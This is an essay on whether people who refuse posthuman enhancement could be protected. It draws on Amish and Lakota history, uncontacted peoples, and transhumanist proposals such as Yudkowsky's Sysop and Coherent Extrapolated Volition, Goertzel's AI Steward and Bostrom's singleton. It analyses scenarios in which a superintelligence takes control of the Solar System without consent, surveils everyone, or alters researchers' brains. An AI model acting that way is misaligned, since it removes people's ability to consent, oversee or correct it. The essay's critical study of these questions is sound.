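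Institutions could protect someone who refuses a singularity only if they first counted her as a person whom the law protects. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Lakota people. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, miners moved in, and Congress took the land in 1877. American institutions failed to protect the Lakota's ownership even though they worked well enough at the time to protect miners' claims from other miners. More than a century later, in 1980, the Supreme Court recognised that ownership and ruled that the government owed compensation, which came to more than $100 million with interest. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

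Bostrom separately considers a single being, or a small group, that could take over the planet. Police could not stop such a being, so he focuses on its motives. He says its maker would have an obligation to ensure that it was humane and free of psychopathic tendencies. In the FAQ he added that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and that its builders should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternatives. Institutions can still help, because somebody has to demand that case and be able to forbid the launch, but they would have to act beforehand. The farmer's safety would depend on what happened in a laboratory, perhaps years before anyone fenced off her village.

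### The Amish

The Amish are the best evidence that people can refuse much of modern technology and flourish next door to those who accept it. Their North American population passed 400,000 in 2024, according to the yearly count by the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. It doubles about every twenty years because families are large and most children remain Amish. The Amish have no territory of their own. They buy farms at market prices and live among other Americans, set apart mostly by rules about dress, language, schooling, cars and grid electricity.

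The Amish depend on trade with outsiders. They sell milk, vegetables, furniture and building work, and in many settlements most men no longer farm. In the late 1960s, milk companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began to insist that farmers keep their milk in refrigerated tanks. The sociologist Donald Kraybill recounts in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* that church leaders accepted tanks cooled by diesel engines but refused grid electricity and Sunday collections. They could bargain because the companies wanted the milk. Farmers whose milk nobody needed would have to accept whatever terms a buyer offered, and might not find a buyer at all.

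American law makes several exceptions for the Amish, including one from Social Security, the public pension system. Since 1965, self-employed members have been able to opt out if they give up its benefits. They still pay income and property taxes. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to an Amish carpenter who employed other Amish workers. It held that people who choose to go into business can't impose their beliefs on the tax rules that bind everyone in it. Congress later changed the law to cover such employers.

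The farmer would not qualify for this exemption, which covers only members of a recognised religious sect that has existed continuously since the end of 1950 and looks after its own dependants. A village that began refusing enhancement in the 2030s would be too new, and its members might have no religious objection. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the main case on Amish schooling, the Supreme Court remarked that a purely personal and philosophical rejection of modern values, like Henry David Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not have received the same protection. Any law protecting people who refuse a singularity would need a wider basis than the laws that protect the Amish.

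Amish people do not serve in the armed forces or use violence to defend themselves. When the United States had a draft, it let them do civilian work instead, and it defends them along with everybody else. The burden on the country is small because only about one American in 850 is Amish. If half the population refused both enhancement and military service, the other half might be less willing to accept such an arrangement. A very rich posthuman society could probably afford to protect even many refusers, so in this respect the farmer may be better placed than the Amish.

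In other respects, someone who refuses a singularity is worse placed than the Amish. An Amish man can vote, hire a driver, see a lawyer and understand what his neighbours say. The officials who grant him exemptions have the same kind of mind as he does, and some of them had grandparents who lived much as he does now. The Amish show that a community can survive a large difference in technology when the people on either side are nearly alike. They are weak evidence that it could survive beside neighbours whose minds have changed as well.

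### Children born into a refusal

The farmer can refuse for herself, but if her village lasts, most of its people will eventually be those who were born there and never made her choice. Drexler thought that perhaps only a few people would willingly go on living as people do today, with aching joints and approaching death, unless somebody had "brainwashed" them into forgetting the alternatives. That is harsh, but outsiders would suspect the same of any village whose children all chose to stay.

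In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Supreme Court considered whether Amish parents could refuse to send their children to high school. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, because they believed high school would endanger the children's salvation and draw them away from the community. A local court fined each father five dollars. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers, holding that one or two more years of formal schooling would do little for children preparing for Amish life, and that the community already trained them well in farming and household work.

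Wisconsin had argued that some Amish children would leave their community and be unprepared for life outside it. The Court called this speculative and saw no evidence that young people with Amish skills and habits of hard work would become a burden on society. That was reasonable in 1972, when a hard-working eighteen-year-old who could build a barn could find a job almost anywhere, but it would not be if machines did all such work. A court that followed the same reasoning after a singularity might have to rule against the parents.

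Justice William O. Douglas partially dissented because Yoder's daughter Frieda was the only child who had testified about her own beliefs, so he agreed with the result in her father's case but not in the other two. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that parents who cut her education short could rule out those careers before she had a say. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that no child had expressed a wish to go to school against the parents' will.

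People raised Amish can leave. The Amish baptise people as adults, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and a person who leaves before baptism can generally stay on good terms with her family. Congregations may shun someone who leaves afterwards. Around 85% of the children join the church, and more in some of the strictest groups. The figure alone doesn't show whether they join because they are happy there or because they are afraid to lose everybody they know and start again with an eighth-grade education.

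Leaving a village of refusers might be easier in some ways than leaving the Amish. If a clinic could give the farmer's granddaughter ten years of schooling in an afternoon, her lack of schooling would no longer hold her back. But a young Amish woman who moves to the city and hates it can come home much the same person. An enhanced granddaughter might be unable to reverse the treatment or no longer want to, and a village that keeps posthumans out might not let her back. She needs to be able to try life outside before being altered, and someone there has to provide a place for an unaugmented eighteen-year-old to live while she decides.

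A child in one of these communities could wait until she is eighteen to decide about a treatment that stops ageing, since she would lose almost nothing by starting it as an adult. But she couldn't wait that long for a cure for childhood leukaemia, or for an enhancement that works only on an embryo or a growing brain. Courts already override parents in the clearest cases, for example by ordering a blood transfusion for a child whose parents object on religious grounds. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children.

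Bostrom's limit about vulnerable members would let doctors into the farmer's village to treat a dying child. How much more it would allow depends on what outsiders consider normal. If they all have perfect memories and no diseases, an ordinary childhood could look like neglect to them. A rule that parents must provide whatever most children have would end the village within a generation, because parents would have to meet each new outside standard. A rule limited to preventing death and serious suffering would let the village keep most of its way of life, though outsiders would decide what counted as serious.

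### Peoples who refuse contact

Peoples who avoid all contact with the outside world cannot bargain, vote or go to court as the Amish can, and their situation is closer to that of humans living alongside a superintelligence. In October 2025 Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, counted at least 196 of these groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon. Such counts are rough because they rely on abandoned gardens, aerial photographs and the reports of neighbouring peoples. The organisation warned that half the groups could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies acted. Loggers threaten nearly two-thirds of the groups, and miners and ranchers threaten many of the rest.

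"Uncontacted" is a misleading word for people who often know about outsiders and have good reason to avoid them. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, seized an elderly couple and four children on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, and took them to Port Blair. All six quickly fell ill. The couple died, and Portman sent the children home with presents. India now forbids anyone to go near the island. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. The police arrested the people who had helped him get there, but not the islanders. In March 2025 they arrested another American, who had gone ashore and left a coconut and a can of cola.

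The islanders' bows can stop a lone missionary like Chau, but they could not stop the Indian navy. The islanders remain separate because India chooses to leave them alone and keeps other people away. A posthuman society that wanted to leave the farmer alone would likewise have to control its own missionaries, tourists and prospectors, any one of whom might be able to do far more damage than Chau.

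Brazil adopted its policy of no contact in 1987, after officials' attempts to attract isolated peoples with gifts were often followed by epidemics. In Peru, about half of the Nahua people died within a few years of meeting loggers in 1984, mostly of respiratory infections to which they had no immunity. A posthuman visitor who carried no germs might still bring something for which the village was unprepared, such as a machine that copied itself or a skill in persuasion like the one Moravec described. But she would probably know far more about preventing such harm than the loggers did.

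Legal protection also often comes too late. Settlers and ranchers in the Brazilian state of Rondônia killed nearly all of one small people in the decades before 1996, when officials found a single survivor. Brazil set aside about 8,000 hectares for him and watched over him from a distance. He refused every approach, lived alone for 26 more years and died in his hammock in 2022. Nobody outside learned his name or his language. The government respected his refusal, but by the time it protected him, the community he might have wished to live in no longer existed.

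### What the village would need

The farmer's village would need land that it couldn't lose to higher bidders or taxes, and the amount depends on how many of its children leave. To keep the population steady, couples need an average of about 2.4 children if 85% stay, or four if only half stay. If families are as large as Amish ones and most children stay, the village would double every twenty years, growing from about 400 people to 12,800 in a century. With a fixed boundary, it would have to limit births or send people away.

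The village would also need air, water and sunlight from a planet it shares with everybody else. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If posthumans raised that sixtyfold with reactors, the waste heat would come to about 2.4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, well over half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in six years. A fence around the valley would not stop the warming, so the village needs limits on what outsiders do in places it has never claimed. Moravec's scheme comes closest to providing them, because it moves the heaviest industry off the Earth. The Amish and the Sentinelese have no such guarantee, and climate change already affects both.

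The village can't defend itself against posthumans, so it needs a defender as strong as they are. That defender could also take over the village whenever it liked. The Amish accept this risk with the United States, which has elections, courts and a long record. The farmer would have to accept it with a defender whose mind she might not be able to understand.

The defender and the neighbours must also keep their word for a very long time. The small uploads that Hanson described think about 260 times faster than a human, and uploads that fast would experience fifty years as 13,000. No human government has kept a promise for even a quarter of that time. Copies of the same unchanging upload might keep a promise more easily than a succession of human governments, but beings that keep redesigning themselves might find it harder.

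Members might also lose the chance to leave safely. Moravec expected that an Ex who failed to keep up with its neighbours in space would probably be "eaten", meaning that others would use its matter and useful thoughts for their own purposes. He thought this could become routine for humans who stayed on Earth too long before leaving. If he was right, the farmer's son could leave fairly safely in the first years. The farmer's great-granddaughter might have the same legal right to go, but she would arrive among beings a century ahead of her and would need one of them to take her in.

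## A superintelligence that enforces consent

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a superintelligence that could be the defender the farmer's village needs. He called it the Sysop, short for system operator, the person who controls what users can do on a shared computer. The Sysop would have similar control over the matter of the Solar System. People could do what they liked with their own share of that matter, but nobody could hurt anyone else without that person's consent.

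### One operator for the Solar System

Yudkowsky came to the idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most humans in the novel are uploads who live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. A few biological humans remain on Earth. Everybody is free, rich and immortal, and nobody makes war. Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explains why the peace holds, when a single aggressor could start a war.

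He thought independent polises would go wrong whether weapons or defences turned out to be stronger. If defences are stronger, a ruler can create trillions of conscious victims inside his own polis and torture them, and nobody outside can break in to stop him. If weapons are stronger, each new seed AI that founds a polis might be an aggressor, and sooner or later one will be. It will swallow everyone who isn't already behind the defences of an existing superintelligence. The farmer has joined no polis, so the aggressor would reach her early.

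If one new superintelligence in a hundred is an aggressor, a hundred of them will probably include at least one. A Sysop would prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. At the same odds, building the Sysop itself carries a 1% risk, but its makers take that risk only once. If the Sysop turned out bad, however, there would be no rival able to correct it.

Yudkowsky therefore expected a friendly superintelligence to set up a single operating system for the Solar System, and later for all of human space. Communities might still live by their own rules in "skins" on top of it, though he doubted the real future would look so familiar. If a community's rules let a person create and abuse another conscious being, the underlying system would intervene.

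He also sketched how this might happen if the first AI became superintelligent very quickly. The AI would develop nanotechnology by the fastest available route, then build a Sysop or turn itself into one. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines, then offer everyone alive a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth of the Solar System each (the population was about six billion), and staying on Earth, perhaps only for long enough to think it over. The offer wouldn't depend on wealth, so the woman across the valley, who wanted enhancement and couldn't afford it, would get it free.

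The farmer can decline to upload, but she is asked only after the machines are in her valley and the Sysop is in charge. Yudkowsky might answer that machines which do nothing to her don't hurt her. Even so, the Sysop would have taken control of everyone without their consent, although its purpose is to enforce consent.

### Pedestrians

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* calls people "pedestrians" if they keep to human limits and twentieth-century technology when they could have more. Yudkowsky took the word from someone known as Debbie the Roboteer. In the analogy, pedestrians are slow and get rained on, but they have rights, and drivers can't run them over.

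He thought the Earth might become a refuge for them if enough people wanted one. He considered it fair to let them have the planet if the fraction of humanity that chose to stay was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. That share is about three millionths, because nearly all the mass is in the Sun. Three millionths of today's eight billion people is 24,000, or sixty villages the size of the farmer's. If people divided up everything except the Sun, the Earth's share would be about one part in 450, and about 18 million people would have to stay.

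Shares of this kind would also protect the farmer from people who multiply faster than she does. An upload could copy himself a million times and demand a million shares. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the available mass once, among the people alive at the time, and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. The copies would then have no claim on the farmer's fields, but her grandchildren would also have to live on what their parents gave them.

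Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence in the refuge, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", because somebody on Earth might otherwise set up a torturer's polis, absorb the other refugees, or write an AI on a home computer to torment it. For people who disliked the feeling of interference, he imagined a Sysop that was invisible in ordinary life. A man could do anything with matter he controlled, but would get an error message if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to show that a being could be all-powerful without being meddlesome.

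### Motives as solid as physical law

The farmer might still wonder why a mind that could do anything would leave her alone forever. Yudkowsky answered this in a message for the SL4 list, which he forwarded to the Extropians in December 2001. He thought humans wrongly fear that every mind will want to boss them about, because they have known only human minds, which evolved to do so. A superintelligence with no wish to interfere could be as safe as one physically unable to, since its motives could be "just as solid and impartial as physical law". It would take no interest in what the farmer did at midnight, so she would have as much privacy as if she lived beyond its reach, and nobody else could bother her either.

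Gordon Worley, another contributor to these discussions, had proposed a version modelled on Unix, a family of computer operating systems in which an account called "root" has authority over everything. As Yudkowsky described it, root is not a conscious process, and reality follows definite rules that do not permit one person to hurt another. Yudkowsky thought this version was less likely to make people think of gods, fathers and tribal chiefs, but also less plausible. He credited Michael Anissimov with a third possibility, in which the first friendly superintelligence quietly adjusts the laws of physics. In each case, anyone who tried to hurt the farmer would fail, and Yudkowsky asked what difference the reason made, except to human psychology.

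The protection could fail in different ways depending on whether fixed rules or a mind enforces it. An ordinary Unix system checks whether a user has permission to change a file, not why he wants to. A reality built on the same principle could stop anybody from moving the atoms in the farmer's body without her permission. It would have more trouble stopping a neighbour from damming the stream above her land or frightening her out of her house with noises, because he never touches her. Somebody would have to foresee every such harm and write a rule for it. A mind could recognise a harm that nobody had foreseen, but her safety would then depend on its judgement, which might be mistaken or might change.

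The comparison with physical law also assumes that the builders have succeeded. Unlike gravity, a superintelligence would have to be designed correctly, and people have no experience of relying on one. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a mind with the right motives would not endanger the farmer. It doesn't show that anyone can make such a mind, which he treated as a separate problem.

### The enlightened despot

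Robert Bradbury complained on the Extropians list that in such a future people could develop only as far as an "overlord" was willing to grant favours. Yudkowsky replied that this assumed the Sysop might refuse. A tribal chief grants favours selectively, to get something in return or because he enjoys meddling, but a Sysop would have neither motive, he argued. People could also rewire their own neurons without its help, though Yudkowsky advised against it.

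Anders Sandberg made a more detailed case in August 2001, in an exchange with Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sandberg thought a Sysop had the same flaw as an enlightened despot. A despot who means well still rules badly, because he can't find out accurately what everybody wants. A machine that could find out would have to handle about as much information as the rest of society. Whenever anything else in society grew more complex, the machine would have to grow too. So either growth would stop, or people would live inside a system that spent most of its resources watching itself.

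Atkins answered that the Sysop needed to match only the most complex single being, not all beings combined. Once it had examined something, it would recognise it in future, and it could spread copies of itself as society expanded. He expected it to be a steady overhead, like electricity or government. He compared it to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it.

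His estimate works if each danger comes from one being acting alone. But harmless beings can be dangerous in combination, as when thousands of sensible people withdraw their savings on the same morning and bring down a bank. A million beings form about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more, so checking combinations would be much more work for an operator than checking individuals. The Constitution is also a text that judges and police officers enforce. Voters can replace the people who appoint them, and large enough majorities can amend the text. The Sysop would contain the rules, interpret them and enforce them, and nobody could vote it out.

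Sandberg also argued that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computation could determine whether they were dangerous. Atkins doubted this, saying that the Sysop could simulate whatever it came across and see what it did. Sandberg was right about the general case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of whether it will ever take a particular harmful step. A simulation shows only what a program does before the simulation ends.

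The Sysop might not need to know in advance whether a program is harmful, though, because it could let an unfamiliar program run and halt it when it began to do harm. The Sysop would then have to watch every program for as long as it ran, and it still couldn't stop harm that is complete as soon as it starts. It would have to forbid whole areas of technology to prevent harm of that kind, or accept some risk. Sandberg feared that such restrictions would keep people from scattering widely enough for some to survive a disaster.

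He preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters happened and countermeasures emerged. Atkins said he wouldn't like even a relatively small disaster that killed 100,000 people, and that nobody had shown him a better way to avoid one. The farmer has particular reason to side with Atkins, because if safety comes from constantly adopting new countermeasures, people who adopt nothing new are in the most danger.

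In December Jeff Bone took up the argument with Atkins on SL4. Atkins had written that a Sysop was meant to create the most perfect universe possible, and that preventing even a tenth of the bad things would be worthwhile. He had also said that the Institute was building a seed mind rather than a Sysop, and that this mind would decide for itself what to become. If it stayed friendly, he said, it would not become anything that wasn't worth the risk. Bone doubted that anyone could come up with a definition of a most perfect universe that everybody would accept. He also saw a trade-off between safety and liberty, and, writing three months after the attacks of 11 September, pointed to what fear was already doing to civil liberties.

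Bone found the assurance about the seed mind circular, and he had a point. If people call an AI friendly only when it chooses well, the farmer learns nothing from "a friendly AI will choose well" about the AI that somebody is going to switch on. Bone still supported the project as the best available attempt.

### Whether anyone could leave

Jim Fehlinger raised the question of an exit in a March 2001 exchange with Yudkowsky. He wrote that forever is a long time, and that the Sysop might change over the ages in some way nobody had foreseen. He asked whether it would let a person take control of his own computing matter, split off a universe of his own and leave the Sysop behind for good. He also asked whether that person could take a friend with him, and whether everybody could leave by unanimous agreement.

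Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop is a friendly superintelligence that has concluded that the Sysop Scenario is the friendliest arrangement. If something broke the scenario, the superintelligence would reject it and stop being a Sysop, and people could then leave in a lifeboat that had no Sysop. Torture and child abuse might return to the universe, but the alternative would have been extinction. He had in mind the catastrophe in Egan's *Permutation City*, where simulated creatures develop a theory of their world that destroys the world of the uploads who made them, and he thought such a disaster wildly implausible. He offered the lifeboat only for that kind of disaster, and he never said whether anyone could leave while the Sysop was working normally.

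His other arguments suggest that nobody could leave. He wanted a single operator because anyone beyond its reach with enough matter and computing power could create victims and torture them. Even a unanimous vote to dismiss the Sysop would exclude people who did not yet exist but would need its protection. The farmer has no interest in torturing anybody, but a torturer who wanted to leave would say the same. The Sysop could let her go without a computer and check every few decades that her descendants had not built one, but she would still be under its supervision.

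Fehlinger's worry about slow change is also unresolved. Yudkowsky described a Sysop that notices when its own arrangement has failed, and Atkins relied on it to change its mind if it found a better way. But a Sysop whose judgement had gone wrong might not notice the failure, and anyone living under it who did would have no means of acting.

In December 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had given up on the Sysop Scenario because a substantial minority of people, including senior extropians, apparently could not understand it. He blamed something in the human brain that made people see a tribal chief, however often he lectured against it. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he wrote. He had not decided that it was wrong. In the message he forwarded a few minutes later, he called the scenario a prediction rather than a decision, since the first friendly superintelligence would determine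 whether anyone needed a Sysop. He thought it was worth discussing only because it showed that war between transhumans had at least one conceivable solution.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* applies the same reasoning to the critics. If no single entity can be trusted with power, or if the misery of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the misery of people in torturers' polises, a friendly AI that discovered either fact would set up several independent civilisations instead. This is a reasonable way to avoid fixing the future in advance, but it leaves the farmer with nobody to bargain with, because the programmers say the decision isn't theirs and the mind that will make it does not exist yet.

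### Protection at the price of insulation

A world with something like a Sysop in charge would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a machine, a tyrant, a world democracy, or a strong set of global norms that includes the means of enforcing them.

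Under that definition, an agency that allocates territory could protect the farmer's valley from every bidder and thief. It could also give the valley to somebody else, and no one could overrule it.

The central difficulty with using a superintelligence to protect people who refuse one is that they can't be insulated from it. Once nanotechnology and AI are widespread, almost anyone in the Solar System could harm a farmer who refuses these technologies. To protect her, the superintelligence must be able to see what each of those people is doing and stop any of them. It must also be able to see what she is doing, because other people who refuse need the same protection, and the danger to them might come from her village. She can have a firm guarantee that nobody will change her body or mind, but it comes from a power that reaches into her valley as it reaches everywhere else.

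She might think this a good exchange. She already lives under a government that could seize her farm, and she rarely thinks about it. A Sysop that never took bribes or lost her paperwork could be a great improvement. But she can vote against her government, or move to another country if it becomes intolerable, whereas under a Sysop she could rely only on its good intentions.

How much of the dairy farmer's life the Sysop would protect depends on what counts as harm. If the rule covers only attacks on people and their property, outsiders may still drive the price of her milk down to nothing or persuade all her neighbours to upload. If it covers every effect a person doesn't want, she could forbid the machine dairy that undersells her, and perhaps her son's departure, because it would grieve her. Eight billion people with the same right could forbid nearly everything, including one another's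 refusals. A workable rule lies between these two, and the Sysop would decide where.

Waste heat is a good test because no single reactor would add enough to hurt the farmer. To grant even her modest wish that the weather stay as it is, the Sysop would have to ration energy for everyone, and so control a whole economy.

If an impenetrable shield were possible, it could protect the village without a Sysop, but it would protect a polis run by a torturer just as well.

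### Choice as one value among three

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that advanced AI should follow a principle of "Voluntary Joyous Growth", under which it would maximise happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He did not want to make consent an absolute rule, but he included choice because an AI that valued only happiness and growth might painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones.

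Under this principle, choice would matter a good deal but could be overridden. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. The farmer, who wants to be left alone with her thirty cows, would therefore probably lose her pasture if uploads wanted it. Solar panels on that land could power hundreds of thousands of small, fast uploads, adding far more minds and new ideas than she could.

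Goertzel considered a version of the principle that puts choice first and uses joy and growth only to settle conflicts. This would protect the farmer's decision not to upload, since nobody else needs her to do it, but joy and growth would still be used to settle a dispute over her field. He preferred the original principle because he worried that if choice always came first, everyone might decide to live alone in a private video game for ever, without becoming any happier or wiser.

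He also doubted that an AI would keep honouring a specific promise. He suspected that a rule such as "Don't kill humans" would be unlikely to survive while an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, and that abstract principles had a better chance. He called this an intuition and wanted researchers to test it on simple self-modifying AIs. If he was right, a promise to preserve one valley is the kind that would disappear. But an abstract principle might not help much, because an AI could keep the principle and change how it applies it. For example, it could remain committed to growth for a million years but apply that principle less and less to cows.

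Goertzel still saw a practical reason to make the promise. More people would support the transition if its builders made every effort to let anyone who wished go on living on Earth as they do now. But he did not believe anybody could guarantee this. He listed three things the builders could do: lie about the guarantee, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against most people's wishes. He chose persuasion, which is honest but would leave the farmer exposed to a risk that other people had accepted.

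The alternative he took seriously was a "Singularity Steward", or AI Big Brother. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans but would not try to improve itself. It would aim to keep the human condition roughly as it is, but with less disease and hunger. People might live in small city-states among others who shared their tastes. The Steward would allow slow, careful research into more radical technologies, but a larger transition could follow only if both it and the vast majority of humans agreed.

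Of all these proposals, the Steward's world would look the most familiar to the farmer, but it would also intrude the most. A Sysop has to stop people from harming one another, whereas a Steward has to stop them from inventing anything that might end the arrangement. Goertzel imagined it searching surveillance data from everywhere, and perhaps scanning brains around the world for thoughts about molecular machinery or self-modifying AI. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. If it did scan brains, the farmer's son would have to be careful what he thought about. The woman across the valley would not get the enhancement she wanted.

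Goertzel disliked the idea because it clashed with the values he wanted to spread, but he thought it might still be the best choice if experiments showed that self-improving AI was too dangerous. He also suspected that whoever built a Steward would be a political bloc pursuing its own interests. The Steward might then preserve someone else's version of the human condition instead of the farmer's.

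### Asking humanity instead

A few months after Goertzel's essay, Yudkowsky (2004) published a plan, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that no longer made consent the basic rule. In this plan, the first superintelligence would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. The superintelligence would make a much larger correction of this kind for everyone. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and leave matters open where they did not. If humanity's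 wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. Depending on humanity's extrapolated wishes, the system could set up a Sysop, or it could be replaced with a constitution, a different superintelligence or nothing at all. He warned that something about the future was guaranteed to horrify us, as the year 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. One of his examples was that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not".

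Yudkowsky deliberately left this open in the plan. He considered basing the AI on each individual's own volition, which would in effect have given everybody a separate piece of the future to run as they liked. He rejected this as a first step because he thought it could not be undone. Separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules by which they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right at the first attempt. A collective system could still decide to give individuals control over their own lives.

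They would also have to settle who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby does not want to become an adult human. Its parents want that for it, and its genes direct its growth that way. An AI that faithfully extrapolated the baby's wishes might turn it into something very strange. Yudkowsky thought that most people would want to prevent this, and that a strictly individual system would give them no say. The same problem would arise for every child born in the farmer's village.

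Yudkowsky had also become less sure about consent. He described himself as a former "protected memory" libertarian, someone who ruled out even the smallest touch without permission. The term comes from the computer feature that keeps one program from altering another's data. He had since come to think that people affect one another without consent all the time, and that much of what is good in human nature would be lost if this stopped.

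Christian Rovner, whose questions appear in the essay, was uncomfortable with a plan in which 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky asked whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted it to have power only over the minority themselves. Yudkowsky replied that even this would impose libertarianism on all of humankind. He accepted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a system that allowed coercion, but he wasn't certain enough of libertarianism to build it in. He guessed that humanity would later add a bill of rights, and said that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

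His argument about what can be undone leads to a different conclusion when applied to the farmer. If a collective system leaves her alone, it can reconsider later. If it uploads her against her will, and she was right that a copy would not be her, no later decision can bring her back. Caution about irreversible steps is therefore a reason to protect individual refusals from the start, at least when they concern a person's own body. Yudkowsky's worry about babies doesn't apply to an adult who has refused.

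The essay did contain some safeguards for people like her. Yudkowsky first proposed that agreement should be harder to create than to block, so that a strong, clear objection from 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference among 60%. Forced uploading would need very wide agreement under that rule. But 10% of humanity is 800 million people, and only one person in 20 million lives in the farmer's village. In the same essay, he then reduced the rule to an option that humanity might choose later, because he feared it would make the programmers' first mistakes too hard to correct.

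He also suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before they irrevocably started the system, and could only approve or reject it. If the prediction showed the farmer being uploaded by force, the judge could reject it. But the judge would have been told to expect horrifying things and to doubt that the past should have a veto over the future, and so might accept the forced upload as one of those things and approve the outcome.

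Yudkowsky continued to hold that builders should not write their own ideals into an AI. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later summary of his views, lists libertarianism and socialism among those to leave out. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the plan, recommends it only to builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. Under the plan, the AI would still act on what most existing humans would want. So the farmer can keep her way of life if most of humanity, thinking at its best, would want people like her to be able to refuse.

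The AI would also extrapolate the farmer herself. It might conclude that she would choose to upload if she knew more and thought faster, just as Fred would choose box B. Yudkowsky warned people against reasoning this way about each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a helpful friend should accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to run their lives. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions because it might be able to predict this correctly, but the farmer would have no way to check whether it had.

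## Whether a refusal can be informed, free and lasting

Yudkowsky's plan would let a superintelligence override the farmer's refusal if it predicted that a wiser version of her would accept. Other transhumanists gave more weight to the refusal itself. Whether it deserves that weight depends on whether she knows what she is refusing, whether the decision is really hers, and whether she can keep refusing through years of further offers.

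### A right that works in both directions

In *Morphological Freedom*, a talk in Berlin, Sandberg (2001) derived a right to change one's body from rights that most people already accept. He began with the right to life and the right to seek happiness. Both require freedom, because people have different ideas of happiness and need to be able to try different ways of living. But freedom is worth little to someone whose body other people control, since she has to obey whoever threatens it. So a free person must have a right to her own body, and if her happiness depends on altering it, she may do so. Sandberg counted the brain as part of the body, so he thought freedom of thought includes the freedom to change one's brain.

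Sandberg described morphological freedom as a negative right, which limits what other people may do to a person but does not oblige them to help her. Others may not stop a man from turning his skin green, but they don't have to pay for it. The same rule forbids forcing anyone to change. The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013) traces the term to a 1993 article by Max More, who defined it only as the ability to alter one's body at will, whereas Sandberg explicitly included the freedom to refuse.

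He was thinking partly of disabled people. Suppose doctors learn to cure many disabilities, and a government official realises that a cure would cost less than a lifetime of care. Many people would gladly accept. Others have built their lives and their sense of themselves around a disability, and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. Sandberg thought they would need laws against discrimination and a tolerant public as well as a ban on forced treatment, because the official could still publicly accuse them of wasting taxpayers' money. When a reader on the Extropians list praised his "right to remain handicapped", Sandberg replied that some self-professed transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting that right. Posthumans might see the farmer much as the official sees disabled people, since by their standards she would be slow, forgetful and dying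 of a treatable condition.

Sandberg also had a political reason for defending both freedoms together. Laws that rest on fear of new medicine lose support as the medicine becomes familiar. But if the same right lets the farmer decline an implant and lets her son take one, the son has his own reason to defend it.

Bostrom similarly said in the FAQ that transhumanists want a world in which people may choose to remain unenhanced and others respect the choice. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he wrote that people should be able to choose which enhancements, "if any", they want, though he allowed restrictions where one person's choice substantially affects others. If people could stay young and healthy and some still chose to die, he would regret their choice but thought that others must respect it. The farmer would be making the same choice, with a slower death, if she turned down a treatment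 for ageing.

Bostrom also suspected that many people who defend ageing and death would take the treatment once someone offered it. One can respect a refusal while suspecting that it rests on an illusion, but a less tolerant person might conclude that it isn't a real refusal. Sandberg's argument helps the farmer only partly here, because he confined it to informed, consenting adults and set aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a difficult case. An upgrade to posthuman capacities could easily include such changes.

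### Judging a life one cannot imagine

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom compares people who try to imagine posthuman life to chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships. If the comparison is right, people who refuse posthuman life don't fully know what they are turning down.

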